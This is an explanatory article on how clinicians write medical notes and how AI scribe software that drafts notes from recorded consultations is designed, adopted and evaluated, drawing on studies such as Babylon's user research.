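# Clinical note-taking and the design of software that writes medical notes

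## What is a clinical note, and what does note generation software do?

A clinical note is the written record of one consultation between a clinician and a patient, in person or by video. The clinician who saw the patient writes it. This is most often a doctor or a nurse practitioner, but dentists, psychologists and optometrists write notes too. The note goes into the electronic health record, the computer system that also holds the patient's test results, prescriptions and letters. Clinicians spend a good part of the working day on these records, and some companies now sell software that records the consultation and drafts the note. These products are called AI scribes, or ambient scribes because the microphone picks up the ordinary conversation in the room. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it.

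### Who reads a note

For a long time, clinicians wrote notes for themselves and each other. *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* lists the traditional purposes as refreshing the author's memory, recording the reasoning behind a diagnosis, informing colleagues, justifying charges and helping reviewers judge the quality of care. Few clinicians thought of the patient as a reader until about fifteen years ago. Since April 2021, US federal rules have given nearly all patients quick online access to their notes. In *User-Driven Research of Medical Note Generation Software*, Knoll, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) describe the development of note generation software at Babylon, a digital healthcare company whose clinicians saw patients by video. A Babylon note informed the next clinician, went to the patient after the call, and served as evidence if anyone later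 disputed the care.

Hanson, Stephens and colleagues (2012), in *Quality of outpatient clinical notes*, asked 163 people at six US military health facilities what makes a note good. The participants were 61 clinicians, 52 nurses and other support staff, 31 patients and carers, and 19 administrators. All four groups wanted notes to be concise, accurate and well organised, with enough information and an explanation of the clinician's thinking. Only clinicians and administrators cared how easily the note translates into billing codes, and only patients wanted their medical problems in order of priority. Nurses asked for infection alerts and a record of the care and teaching the patient received.

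A single note can serve several readers, but words that help one can hurt another. In *Primary care staff's views and experience of patients' online access*, a GP (general practitioner, the British family doctor) gave the example of "query Ca", shorthand for a possible cancer. The GP expected to stop writing it once patients could read the record, and feared that the next doctor might then not think of cancer. Insurers can also influence what staff write. A German psychiatrist in *Psychiatrists' perceptions of conditions and consequences* said that health insurers indirectly, and senior doctors quite directly, encouraged staff to make patients look sicker on paper than they were, so that the insurer would not withdraw payment. This becomes awkward when a patient who has made good progress reads the record.

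Readers also disagree about length. Mental health staff in *Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* reported writing short, technical, risk-focused notes for colleagues, and fuller, plainer ones when they expected the patient to read them. Regulators want detail. According to *Generative Language Models and Open Notes*, guidelines such as those of the UK's General Medical Council call for records that include even minor concerns. A clinician looking back at an old consultation usually wants very little. In *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026), one GP said that catching up on the previous consultation took five minutes with AI-generated notes and would have taken 20 seconds with the GP's own brief ones. Other clinicians in the same study welcomed the extra detail as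 protection in case of a legal claim.

The scoping review *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* adds relatives and carers to the list of readers, and they may see a note without the clinician's knowledge. One clinician quoted in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* proposed abandoning the single note, so that AI could write one version for the "billing overlords" while doctors wrote to each other in free text. Usually one note still serves every reader, so any judgement of a draft's quality depends partly on which reader the judge has in mind.

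### The SOAP order

Many notes follow an order that goes back to the American physician Lawrence Weed, who in 1969 recommended a standard structure for outpatient notes. Its initials spell SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. An invented note for a twisted ankle might look like this:

- **Subjective:** Twisted R ankle on stairs yesterday. Pain on outer side. Can walk. No previous injury.
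- **Objective:** Mild swelling over outer ankle. No bony tenderness. Takes four steps unaided.
- **Assessment:** Sprain. Fracture unlikely.
- **Plan:** Rest, ice, ibuprofen. Return if unable to bear weight, or if no better in 2 weeks.

The order separates the patient's account from the clinician's own observations, and both of these from the clinician's judgement, so a colleague who sees the patient a week later can check the reasoning. A seemingly trivial remark such as "no bony tenderness" helps explain why the clinician did not order an X-ray. Clinicians call an absent finding of this kind a pertinent negative. If it is left out, a reader cannot tell from the note that it is missing.

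### From conversation to signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes AI scribes as a chain of stages, each working only on the output of the one before. An early mistake can therefore end up in the note.

Note generation begins with a recording. In the English clinics that Cresswell and colleagues observed, the clinician greeted the patient, asked for consent and switched on the scribe, which ran on the desktop computer or a phone. The microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, and the device measures that signal thousands of times a second and stores the measurements as numbers. The later stages work only from this recording, so they cannot recover a swelling that the clinician saw but did not mention. Some clinicians have changed how they talk for this reason. Dina Capalongo, a Pennsylvania doctor in KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly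 See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, now says aloud what she is doing and finding as she examines a patient.

Next, a speech recognition program estimates which words most probably produced the recorded sounds. Often more than one sequence of words is plausible, especially when people talk over each other, speak with an accent the program handles poorly, or use specialist terms. The software then groups the speech by voice and labels each voice as clinician, patient or someone else. If a label is wrong, a doctor's question about chest pain can become the patient's report of chest pain, even when every word is right.

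The software then turns the transcript into a note. It is tempting to call this step summarising, and it does involve leaving most of the conversation out. Knoll and colleagues argue that it is also a kind of translation, because a note contains medical terms and inferences that nobody spoke. Their appendix has an example from a mock consultation about hearing loss, with part of the transcript next to the note that the consulting clinician (not the software) wrote. Some of the patient's phrases have close counterparts in the note:

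| Patient's words | Clinician's note |
|---|---|
| "I can't really hear as well as I used to" | "difficulty hearing left ear" |
| "like a ringing in my left ear" | "tinnitus" |
| "kind of a bit sick or a bit dizzy" | "light nausea/ dizziness" |
| "it only lasted a couple of days" | "resolved spontaneously" |

"Tinnitus" translates the patient's description into the word a colleague would search for. "Resolved spontaneously" goes beyond translation. The patient mentioned an episode about a year earlier that lasted a couple of days, and the clinician recorded that it had cleared up without treatment. The left ear is a similar case. In the printed extract, the patient says the ringing is on the left but never says which ear hears badly, so the clinician either learned that later in the call or inferred it. The clearest example of summarising is a line that rules out discharge, fever, itchiness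 and pain in five words, which presumably took several questions and answers to establish. The remark that the patient "looks well" is based on what the clinician saw, so no transcript would contain it.

A program that only picked out the most important sentences of the transcript would produce a poor note. The software has to rephrase and, to some extent, infer, which makes its output harder to check. A reader can't tell a sound inference from a fabrication (something in the draft that was neither said nor done) by searching the transcript for the words, because the search will find neither.

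The software produces a draft. The clinician reads it and corrects, cuts, adds and rearranges text until the note is fit to sign. Researchers call this post-editing. Some of the added information was never said aloud, such as the prescription numbers and reimbursement codes that clinicians had to supply in the English pilot. Those using a stand-alone product also had to copy the text into the health record by hand, whereas an integrated product sits inside the record system.

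Finally, the clinician signs the note and takes responsibility for its content, regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. Drafts contain enough errors to make this final reading important, but clinicians are mostly trusted to do it. At the University of California, San Francisco, where 70% of physicians use an AI scribe, no technical mechanism ensures that they have read a note before they sign it, according to Medical Economics' *Take note* (2026).

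### Dictation, human scribes and AI scribes

Clinicians have long used speech software to dictate notes. The clinician composes the note and speaks it into a microphone, usually after the patient has left, and the software types it out. The software may transcribe a word incorrectly, but the clinician has already decided what belongs in the note and how to word it.

A human scribe is an assistant who writes the note while the clinician talks with the patient. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, Cheng (2026) credits human scribes with some success against burnout among doctors. A scribe in the room can see the examination and ask the doctor afterwards what a remark meant.

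An AI scribe does a human scribe's job using only audio. The hard part is selecting what belongs in the note, which dictation software never had to do. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, gave Medical Economics the example of a patient who mentions chest pain early on, digresses about a grandchild playing soccer, and only then mentions being short of breath. A useful note puts the two symptoms together and leaves out the soccer.

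### The models behind the software, and how many clinicians use it

Between about 2020 and 2022, developers mostly took a general summarisation model and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of the task. Babylon's developers started from BART, a publicly available model already trained to summarise news stories, and trained it on 10,000 of the company's own transcripts and notes. Developers had to change the examples to change what such a model wrote. To keep diagnoses and treatment advice out of the drafts, for example, Knoll and colleagues deleted those parts from the training notes and trained the model again. Today's AI scribes use large language models, which are trained on far more text and follow written instructions called prompts. Developers can now add a new kind of document by writing a prompt instead of collecting thousands of examples, so the same product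 can draft a SOAP note, a referral letter and a summary for the patient. Someone must also decide who may edit the prompt. A supplier in the English pilot recalled that clinicians kept wanting to adjust theirs, and that the health service organisation refused because it had not approved the changes.

About three in ten US physicians were using AI for this kind of work at the start of 2026. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of physicians used it to create progress notes, care plans or discharge instructions, up from 20% in 2024. Doximity, an online network for physicians, asked more narrowly about voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes and found that 29% used them in January 2026, up from 20% the previous April. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of the 2,784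 US hospitals using health records from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted an ambient AI tool by June 2025. But the study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one, however few of the hospital's doctors used it. Epic has since released its own scribe, so the share has probably grown.

Estimates of how many British GPs use AI scribes depend heavily on whom researchers ask. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, found that 40% of 598 GPs were using one in September and October 2025. Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 GPs three months later and found that 212 (21%) used AI to write notes during consultations. Use is unlikely to have halved over one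 winter, so the gap probably reflects differences between the surveys. They worded their questions differently, and Derksen and colleagues recruited through a market research company and ended up with a larger share of young and male GPs than the profession has. The surveys support only a rough estimate of between a fifth and two-fifths of GPs.

### Kinds of study

Researchers have studied note generation software in several ways. In interviews, they ask clinicians, usually one at a time, how they work and what they would want from a tool. In a co-design workshop, clinicians and designers sketch and criticise possible versions of a product together. In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person does some or all of the work that users believe the software is doing, so designers can test an idea before anyone builds it. In a live test, clinicians use working software in real consultations, as five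 Babylon clinicians did with the company's system for three weeks. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign clinicians either to the software or to their usual way of working, so that a difference in the results is unlikely to arise because the keenest clinicians chose the tool. In an audit of notes, researchers compare drafts or signed notes with a recording or transcript of the consultation and count what is missing, wrong or made up.

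## How do clinicians take notes without AI?

Before Babylon's designers drew any screens, they asked how the company's clinicians already took notes. A user researcher interviewed seven clinicians individually for an hour each. Five were GPs and two were advanced nurse practitioners, nurses with further training that lets them diagnose and prescribe. All seven worked in the UK and had spent at least a year at Babylon. Knoll and colleagues wanted to know what the clinicians considered a good note, how they divided their attention between the note and the patient, and whether taking notes played any part in their decisions.

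Six of the seven clinicians said they had to write the note during the call, though they would have preferred to give the patient their full attention. A UK consultation typically lasts ten minutes, and a clinician who leaves the note until afterwards is late for the next patient.

The clinicians had found ways to type less. Two used text expanders, which replace a short keyword with a prewritten passage. Three pasted from templates they had made themselves, for example in a Word document, and one dictated action plans. All seven reread and edited their own drafts before finalising them, usually once the call was over. They corrected spelling and grammar, moved text around and filled in whatever they had left unfinished.

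### Five habits

Knoll and colleagues sorted what they heard into five habits and nicknamed each one. The twisted ankle from the invented SOAP note can illustrate them.

Touch-typers write the note live, and might have "Twisted R ankle on stairs yesterday" on the screen before the patient finishes describing the fall. Sketchers type placeholders, perhaps "ankle, stairs, walks?", and turn them into sentences after the call. Doodlers use the note's fields as scratch space. A doodler might put "ibuprofen: stomach?" in the history field as a reminder to ask about ulcers, then delete it or move the answer to the plan. Memorisers watch and listen throughout, then write nearly the whole note from memory after the patient has gone. Pen pals jot "R ankle, 4 steps OK" on paper because they worry that a patient who hears typing will feel ignored.

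The scoping review *Workarounds in Electronic Health Record Systems* lists eight studies in which staff prioritised the patient over the computer, for instance by writing on paper and entering the information later. Some doctors also use official documents as working notes. In *From Text to Treatment*, Zakreuskaya, Buschek and colleagues (2024) report 144 hours of observation in a German hospital, where doctors usually began a patient's discharge letter on admission and consulted it throughout the stay, although the letter is officially a summary for whoever treats the patient next. In *Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021), doctors in Seattle said they used their daily notes partly as a "note to self", to remember things from one day to the next.

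The seven interviews show that these habits exist and that software designed for only one of them will not suit some users, but they are too few to show how common each habit is. Knoll and colleagues did not publish a count for those seven clinicians. They report that about 90% of the clinicians in their later studies were touch-typers, sketchers or doodlers, but each of those studies had only five participants, and one clinician can have more than one habit.

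The other counts from the interviews are just as imprecise. Even in a random sample of seven UK clinicians, an answer from two of them would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 4% and 71%. These seven were not a random sample. All of them consulted by video, and their employer was both developing the software and conducting the interviews. GPs who see patients in person have to examine them, and can't easily type while doing so. Knoll and colleagues warn that a design based on UK data and practice may not transfer to other countries without substantial changes.

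### Does writing the note help a clinician think?

Two of the seven clinicians said that writing helped them organise their thoughts and reach a plan. The other five saw it as administrative record-keeping that took time they would rather have spent with patients. Software that writes the notes saves clinicians the typing, but if the two are right, they may also lose some of the thinking they do as they write.

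In *Clinical documentation*, Mamykina, Vawdrey and colleagues (2012) describe a time-and-motion study at a New York teaching hospital in 2010. An observer shadowed 11 residents (doctors in specialist training) for close to 100 hours, logging each activity, and recorded 96 sessions of note-writing. On average, the residents changed activity more than ten times per note, switching between typing, reading older notes, checking handwritten to-do lists, pasting in laboratory results and occasionally phoning or speaking to a colleague. A daily progress note, which records how a hospital patient is doing, took them 13.4 minutes.

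Mamykina and colleagues concluded that note-writing is mainly synthesis. The residents assembled each account from sources scattered around the record, interpreting the information as they went, rather than writing down an account they already had in their heads. Writing could also prompt them to act. For example, a doctor listing a patient's medications might remember a decision to change a dose and go straight to the ordering screen.

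This only partly supports the two Babylon clinicians. An observer can log that a doctor opened a test result, but not whether the doctor was thinking about it or just fetching a number. The record system also kept notes and results on separate screens, so the residents would have had to switch often even if they had already made up their minds. The residents' own explanations are more informative. Some wrote their notes before the morning ward round and said this helped them pull the case together and choose what to present. Others waited until the end of the shift so the note would include everything that had happened. By then they had made most of the day's decisions, so the note can hardly have guided those, though it may have helped the next morning. A few of the less experienced residents started early and carried on whenever they had a moment.

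Hospital notes also differ from Babylon's. A resident has to combine days of results, orders and other people's opinions, while a GP on a ten-minute call may be dealing with only a sore ear. Writing may well help more when there is more to combine. Experience may matter too, since all the New York doctors were still in training.

Few researchers have studied this question directly. *Clinicians' reasoning as reflected in electronic clinical note-entry and reading/retrieval* (Colicchio and Cimino, 2019) reviewed qualitative and mixed-methods studies, published up to April 2018, of how clinicians create and use electronic notes. Only three of the 23 studies it found examined how clinicians judge what to document. Another six looked at how clinicians enter notes and showed that screen design affects what they write. So a new tool can change the content of notes even if writing them contributes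 nothing to a clinician's reasoning. The review also found that clinicians read the "assessment and plan" section most. Babylon's designers kept that section out of their drafts, so its clinicians had to write the part that probably takes the most thought.

Doctors have raised a similar worry about copying and pasting. Respondents in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* (2025) said it led people to review information less thoroughly. One faculty member said trainees have to learn to "separate the wheat from the chaff", and respondents felt shortcuts could interfere with this. These are opinions, and settling the matter would require comparing the decisions of clinicians who write their own notes with those of clinicians who don't, which none of these studies did. Both groups at Babylon may well have described their own work correctly, in which case some clinicians would lose more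 than others by using software that writes the whole note.

### How much time notes take

US physicians spent 199 minutes in the electronic health record per day of appointments, or 24.5 minutes per visit, according to Li, Khanna and colleagues (2026). That time included reading old results, ordering tests and drugs, and answering messages, as well as writing notes. Their study, *Electronic health record use factors linked to efficiency and productivity*, analysed usage logs from May 2019 to April 2022 for 218,610 physicians in 413 organisations, excluding surgeons.

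Observation gives a better idea of how much of the time goes on the note itself. In *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, Deeds, Hagan and colleagues (2025) watched 23 clinicians at the Veterans Health Administration, which cares for US military veterans. The clinicians shared their screens and sound with an observer during 211 visits. On average, they spent 35% of an in-person visit working in the record, 46% of a phone visit and 39% of a video visit, although only nine visits were by video. Note-writing alone took an average of 3.3 minutes in person and 4.7 minutes by phone. Deeds and colleagues suspect that clinicians hold back from using the computer when the patient is in front of them, the same concern that led Babylon's pen pals to use paper.

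The veterans' clinicians did most of their writing between patients. The averages work out to about 21 minutes of note-writing during visits and 34 minutes outside them in a four-hour session. These clinicians generally had 30 minutes for a visit and finished in less, so they had gaps to write in. Babylon's clinicians said they had no such gaps, and the contrast makes their explanation for typing during the call more believable. Even so, the veterans' clinicians did not finish their work within the session, and they estimated that administrative work took them another 2.4 hours per working day outside it.

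By this estimate, eight hours of appointments come with nearly two hours of note-writing. Research by Brian Arndt and colleagues suggests a similar figure. The American Medical Association (AMA), which funded the work, reported that primary care doctors' time on notes rose by 2.9 minutes per eight hours of appointments, or 2.3%, which implies a total of a little over two hours. Over the same period, time on orders rose by 23.1 minutes and time on the inbox by 14. Notes take a lot of time but account for little of the recent growth in record work, and software that only writes notes won't reduce the time spent on orders and messages.

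Individual clinicians can differ greatly from the average. In Deeds and colleagues' study, some clinicians spent nearly 20% of an in-person visit in the record and others more than 50%. *Cluster Analysis of Primary Care Physician Phenotypes for Electronic Health Record Use* grouped the primary care doctors of one US network by their usage logs. Notes took 24% of record time in one group and 46% in another, although the two spent similar total time in the record. Differences in patients or in help from other staff may explain some of the gap, but some doctors probably just choose to spend longer on their notes.

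Hospital doctors outside the US also write a great deal. *The impact of medical documentation assistants on process performance measures* cites a Danish emergency department where doctors spent 31% of their time on documentation and 30% on direct patient care, and an Australian teaching hospital where doctors overall spent 14% of their time on documentation and interns, the most junior doctors, spent 22%. The British study *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)* found that resident doctors spent four hours on administration for every hour with patients. Those who used paper notes spent 37% of their time on tasks that involved neither patients nor a doctor's particular skills, compared with 44% for those who used electronic records. The researchers did not assign doctors to either system, so the hospitals that still used paper may have differed in other ways.

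### Copied text and longer notes

Notes grew longer well before AI scribes arrived. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) covers 2.7 million outpatient notes at Oregon Health & Science University. The median length rose from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. Trainees' notes were 26% longer than other doctors', and clinicians who had joined the university more recently wrote longer notes. Newer staff may have written more because they learned to write notes with tools that make it easy to add text.

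By 2018, clinicians typed less than a third of an average outpatient note. The rest came from copying and from templates, which insert standard wording and pull data such as medication lists out of the record. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 notes from an intensive care unit at the same university and found even less typing among residents:

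| Notes | Typed | Copied | From templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient, 2018 (Rule and colleagues) | 29% | 15% | 56% |
| Intensive care, residents, 2017–2022 (Grattan and colleagues) | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Intensive care, senior doctors, 2017–2022 (Grattan and colleagues) | 26% | 17% | 57% |

The residents' notes grew by 21% over those years. In 2017 they typed or dictated 18% of the text, and by 2022 only 9%.

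The widely repeated finding that about half the text in health records is duplicated comes from *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022). The study examined 104 million notes at the University of Pennsylvania's health system and counted text as duplicate if a run of ten words had already appeared in the same patient's notes, whoever wrote it. Overall, 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33% for notes from 2015 to 54% for notes from 2020.

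Templates also produce duplicate text when they print the same headings and medication list at every visit, so clinicians may have pasted less than half of what they signed. In the Oregon outpatient notes, a typical note in 2018 shared 59% of its text with the same clinician's previous note on that patient, but only 15% of the average note was copied and pasted. Pasting is the more likely explanation for duplicate text in hospital notes. Payne and colleagues found that a typical daily note at two Seattle hospitals was 66% similar to the previous day's, although the sections filled mostly by templates made up only 22% of the average note.

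Steinkamp and colleagues attribute clinicians' copying of text from earlier notes to the way record systems work rather than to carelessness. These systems require a new document for every visit and from every author, while many facts about a patient stay true for years. Few people have time to search hundreds of old notes, so the practical way to keep an important fact in view is to copy it into the latest one. If a hospital banned copying and changed nothing else, those facts would be harder to find.

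Payment rules add to the length of notes. A surgeon in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (2026) defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less". Another interview in the study describes templates built to meet these requirements, in which a skin examination counts only if it has its own heading. Patients' access to notes may have had a smaller effect. According to *Open notes sounds great, but will a provider's documentation change?*, cancer clinicians' progress notes grew by about 500 characters, or roughly five sentences, once patients could read them.

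Copied text can be wrong by the time someone signs it. Grattan and colleagues had a reviewer check the copied parts of 173 notes written by residents in 2022 against test results, drug charts and orders. The reviewer found at least one error in 149 of the notes (86%), and about three errors per note on average. One note included the phrase "no new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. Most errors were omissions, such as a plan that left out an antibiotic the patient was due to receive.

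The 86% doesn't show that copying produces more errors than typing, because the reviewer did not check the typed text. Notes with a larger share of copied text contained more out-of-date statements but not more omissions. The figure also gives little indication of how dangerous copied text is. Payne and colleagues asked doctors to judge the risk from text carried over from one day's note to the next. One reviewer saw at least a minimal risk in 23 of 88 pairs of notes and another in 5 of 29, and neither found a major one. A typical example was a note saying that surgeons would operate "today" when they had operated the day before.

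Patients notice copied text too. Those interviewed for *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* said that pasted material could harm their relationship with a clinician and made them feel they had to speak up to have their story recorded correctly. Several warned that repeating a sensitive social history in a note where it isn't relevant could bring back trauma. These problems matter when comparing an AI draft with a clinician's own note. The clinician's note may also be long, repetitive and out of date in places, and the clinician may have typed only a small part of it.

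### Three situations that clinicians expected to defeat the software

Babylon's interviewer also asked the seven clinicians what they thought of software helping with their notes. They had not yet seen a design, so they were predicting from their own work. Three situations stood out in their answers.

Six of the seven clinicians said it was hard to write a note when they suspected a patient of dishonesty, such as hiding something or exaggerating a symptom, because the patient could read it afterwards. The clinician has to avoid a quarrel and still record enough to justify the diagnosis and treatment. Suppose a patient on a video call asks for strong painkillers, reports unbearable back pain, and then bends down easily to pick up a dropped phone. A tactful clinician might write "reports severe pain; bent forward without difficulty on video" and let the next doctor draw the conclusion. Software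 that works only from the call's audio would pick up the reported pain but miss the movement.

Clinicians adjust their wording for patients even when they don't suspect lying. In Nautilus' *Why Reading Your Doctor's Notes Can Be Painful* (2023), the paediatrician Rahul Parikh describes writing "parent insists test be ordered" after failing to persuade a mother that a test was unnecessary. He then imagined her reading the note and rewrote it to say that she was "very concerned about the diagnosis" and had asked for the test after hearing that it would not help. The new version is kinder and arguably more informative, but much longer.

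In *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes*, a survey at the University of Kansas Hospital, 323 of 612 clinicians (53%) said they had changed how they write since US rules gave patients access to their notes. Several commented that their notes had become less direct or less accurate. Yet 83% of the senior doctors said the notes were as useful to other clinicians as before. Most clinicians seem able to write for both patients and colleagues. To do the same, software would need information about what the clinician privately thinks as well as what the patient said.

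The clinicians were also concerned about patients who bring several problems to one appointment. Two of the seven said they try to discourage this, but all of them deal with the extra problems if there is time. Five give each problem its own paragraph in the notes, though the conversation is rarely that organized. A patient may start with an earache, move on to a rash, and mention feeling dizzy while asking about blood pressure tablets. The dizziness could be related to the earache or the tablets, and the clinician has to decide which or record that it is unclear. In this case, at least, the recording contains most of what the software needs, so a better language model could do a better job.

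All seven clinicians said that their notes often include observations that nobody says aloud, such as how the patient looks on the video or behaves during the call. A better language model would not help with these. Clinicians can describe some findings aloud, such as a swollen ankle, as Dina Capalongo does. But they can hardly say "smells of alcohol", "seems afraid of her husband" or "I doubt this account" in front of the patient, and will have to add such remarks to the note afterwards.

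## What did clinicians ask for when shown designs and prototypes?

The Babylon clinicians who predicted these difficulties had not been shown a design. Researchers also asked two groups of Australian GPs to imagine software for their own consultations, again without showing them a design. The GPs were mostly in favour of it, but they had firm views about which parts of the job it should not do.

### What GPs imagined

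Kocaballi, Ijaz and colleagues (2020) held three co-design workshops with 16 GPs. The GPs discussed problems with their consultations, proposed solutions and made rough videos of some of their ideas. The researchers sorted the discussions into three themes: professional autonomy, collaboration between people and AI, and new models of care.

When discussing autonomy, the GPs mostly worried about recording. Unlike an ordinary note, which contains what the doctor chose to keep, a full recording would let someone search the consultation years later for a remark the doctor had missed, and the GPs foresaw legal trouble. They also disliked the prospect of constant auditing, according to *AI Documentation Assistants in Primary Care Settings*, a summary by PCHSS, an Australian research centre involved in the study. Some wanted software that would adapt to each doctor's way of working.

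The GPs were willing to let software handle repetitive tasks and advise on decisions, but they wanted to keep the conversation with the patient. One said that "the point of the doctor is to give suffering meaning", and that a computer could not do this because it has no idea what it means to live or die. Another comparison made in the workshops was with flying, where the autopilot helps throughout the flight and the pilot is there to keep it safe. Some of the GPs' ideas went well beyond notes, such as an app that would let patients add information to their own records. The GPs also questioned why so many AI projects aimed at efficiency rather than patient care.

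Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and colleagues interviewed ten GPs in three Australian states for *Collaboration, not Confrontation*. None had used software that automated text in their record systems, so the interviewer began by explaining terms such as speech recognition and summarisation. GPs who couldn't think of a use for such software heard two scenarios. In one, a patient is about to arrive after a hospital stay and the GP has had no time to read the discharge letter. In the other, an elderly woman with a long medical history joins the practice, where her record is almost empty.

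The GPs wanted software that could pull diagnoses and drugs out of letters, write notes from the conversation, summarise a long record and search it. One suggested that it could also email the patient a summary of the plan after each visit. They wanted to make the final decision on what entered the record. One was content "as long as I could give the final yes or no", and another wanted the software to flag a change and ask before adding it. A third GP asked what the point of AI would be "if you still have to manually go through the whole document". A few others suggested starting with close checks and relaxing them as the software proved reliable.

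Nobody had shown these GPs a transcript, but some doubted they would want one. One called verbatim transcription "too cumbersome". Another feared that a stored conversation would prove the patient had mentioned something the doctor overlooked, and wanted doctors to be able to delete everything except the note they had approved. A third said that writing a note means deciding which points are worth recording, and questioned whether a program would pick the same points as a doctor.

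They also anticipated automation bias, the tendency to check a computer's output less carefully than one's own work. A GP who copies a drug dose from a hospital letter by hand may notice that it looks wrong, but if software copies it, the GP may never think about the number, and the mistake spreads to the next record.

The last four of the ten interviews raised no new topics, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues judged that they had heard enough. This is reasonable evidence that the list of concerns is nearly complete, at least for GPs like these. But ten interviews, like Babylon's seven, can't show how common each concern is. The volunteers may also have been unusually keen. One, who worked in health technology start-ups, warned that older colleagues might feel differently. The two Australian studies share several researchers, so their agreement on human supervision is weaker evidence than agreement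 between separate teams would be. The studies differed in that some of the workshop GPs were anxious about AI that helps with diagnosis, while those interviewed were mostly unworried about being replaced.

For *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI* (2025), Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky asked 38 Australian primary care doctors to complete typical documentation tasks using an interactive prototype set inside a familiar record system. The researchers again concluded that clinicians should keep oversight, and called for trials in real practice.

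### Three mock-ups at Babylon

After the seven interviews, Knoll and colleagues made videos of mock consultations with three possible designs and showed them to five Babylon GPs who had not taken part before. Each GP watched them in a one-hour individual interview.

| | During the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | Live transcript of everything said | Complete note |
| Design 2 | Nothing | Complete note |
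| Design 3 | Note that grows as the conversation goes on | Same note, finished |

All five GPs disliked the transcript because it had too much text and each sentence appeared after a delay. Two people talking for ten minutes easily produce more than a thousand words, most of which won't go in the note. A GP who wanted to check whether the software had recorded an allergy would have to find it among the greetings and repetitions while the patient was already talking about something else.

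The GPs were also uneasy that Designs 1 and 2 showed the note only at the end, because they couldn't tell during the call whether the software was capturing the important points. A clinician who doesn't trust the software to capture them will take notes anyway, so it will save very little typing.

Clinicians strongly preferred Design 3, which shows the note live during the call. Suppose a patient calls about a sore ear, and the screen shows "L ear pain 3 days. No discharge." The GP can see that the software has recorded the complaint correctly, and that the note doesn't mention fever, either because the software missed it or because the GP hasn't asked yet. So the GP can use the live note to check the software and to spot questions they still need to ask. If the note appeared only after the call, the GP would notice the gap after the patient had hung up.

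The comparison leaves some questions open. The designs differed in more than one way (Design 1 combined a live transcript with a late note), and none offered a live note that the clinician could hide. The GPs were also watching a video and had no patient to attend to, which may have made a growing note seem less distracting.

Five GPs is a small sample, but the Babylon GPs' dislike of the transcript is easier to trust because Australian GPs, working in a different health system and speaking to different researchers, had also rejected a word-for-word record. Both groups thought there would be too much text, but the Australians also worried about lawsuits. A better screen layout might solve the first problem without reducing the legal worry.

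The five GPs also worried about the idea itself. They feared that the software would take control of the notes away from them, that it might only transcribe what was said, and that it would use patients' everyday words instead of medical terms.

### Why attention mattered more than time

All five GPs thought the software would be more useful for letting them concentrate on the patient than for saving time, which Babylon's team had assumed would be its main value.

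The earlier interviews help to explain this. Most of those clinicians already wrote their notes during the call, so software that wrote the notes for them would save little time. But typing makes it harder to listen. Without it, the call may still last ten minutes, and the GP can spend more of it looking at the patient and thinking about the answers.

Doctors with a different working day may well rank the benefits differently. One of the Australian GPs said that colleagues struggled to see a patient and write the note within 15 minutes, and valued anything that made recording quicker. Another said that doctors could spend the saved time on the patient in the room or on seeing more patients. A doctor in Toronto said that cutting a consultation from 15 minutes to 10 would be a significant gain because "you can see more patients". An employer might make that choice for the doctor, and the software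 then would not make the doctor's day shorter or calmer.

### A hidden clinician plays the software

A video can't show how a GP will behave when talking to a real person, so Knoll and colleagues next set up a Wizard-of-Oz study with another five Babylon GPs, none of whom had seen the mock-ups. They rebuilt the company's consultation screen in Google Slides, which lets several people edit a page at once. The GP could type notes as usual, next to a panel for the generated note. A second Babylon clinician, one of the researchers, listened to the call and filled in the panel one sentence at a time.

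Each GP held three mock video consultations, covering a urinary tract infection, sinusitis and a mental health problem. An actor played the patient from tightly scripted case cards so that the hidden clinician could paste in prepared sentences. This inexpensive arrangement let the designers test the screen before they had software that could fill it in real time.

The GPs' first consultations were disjointed because they kept glancing at the panel instead of concentrating on the patient. In later consultations they typed less and relied on the panel more, and by the end of the session all five were using parts of the generated notes. They copied the whole generated note and edited it in two-thirds of the consultations, and copied selected statements into their own notes in the rest. Two GPs also read the generated text back to the patient near the end of the call to check that it matched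 the patient's account.

Knoll and colleagues describe three styles of working with the panel:

- **Real-time observers** glanced at it now and then. If the important information was there, they turned back to the patient, and if it was missing, they wrote it down themselves.
- **Real-time augmenters** found the text good but too slow to prompt their next question. They jotted quick notes to use during the call and replaced them afterwards with the more detailed generated version.
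- **Post-call comparers** took full notes as usual and ignored the panel until the patient had gone. They then compared the two and added any details they had missed.

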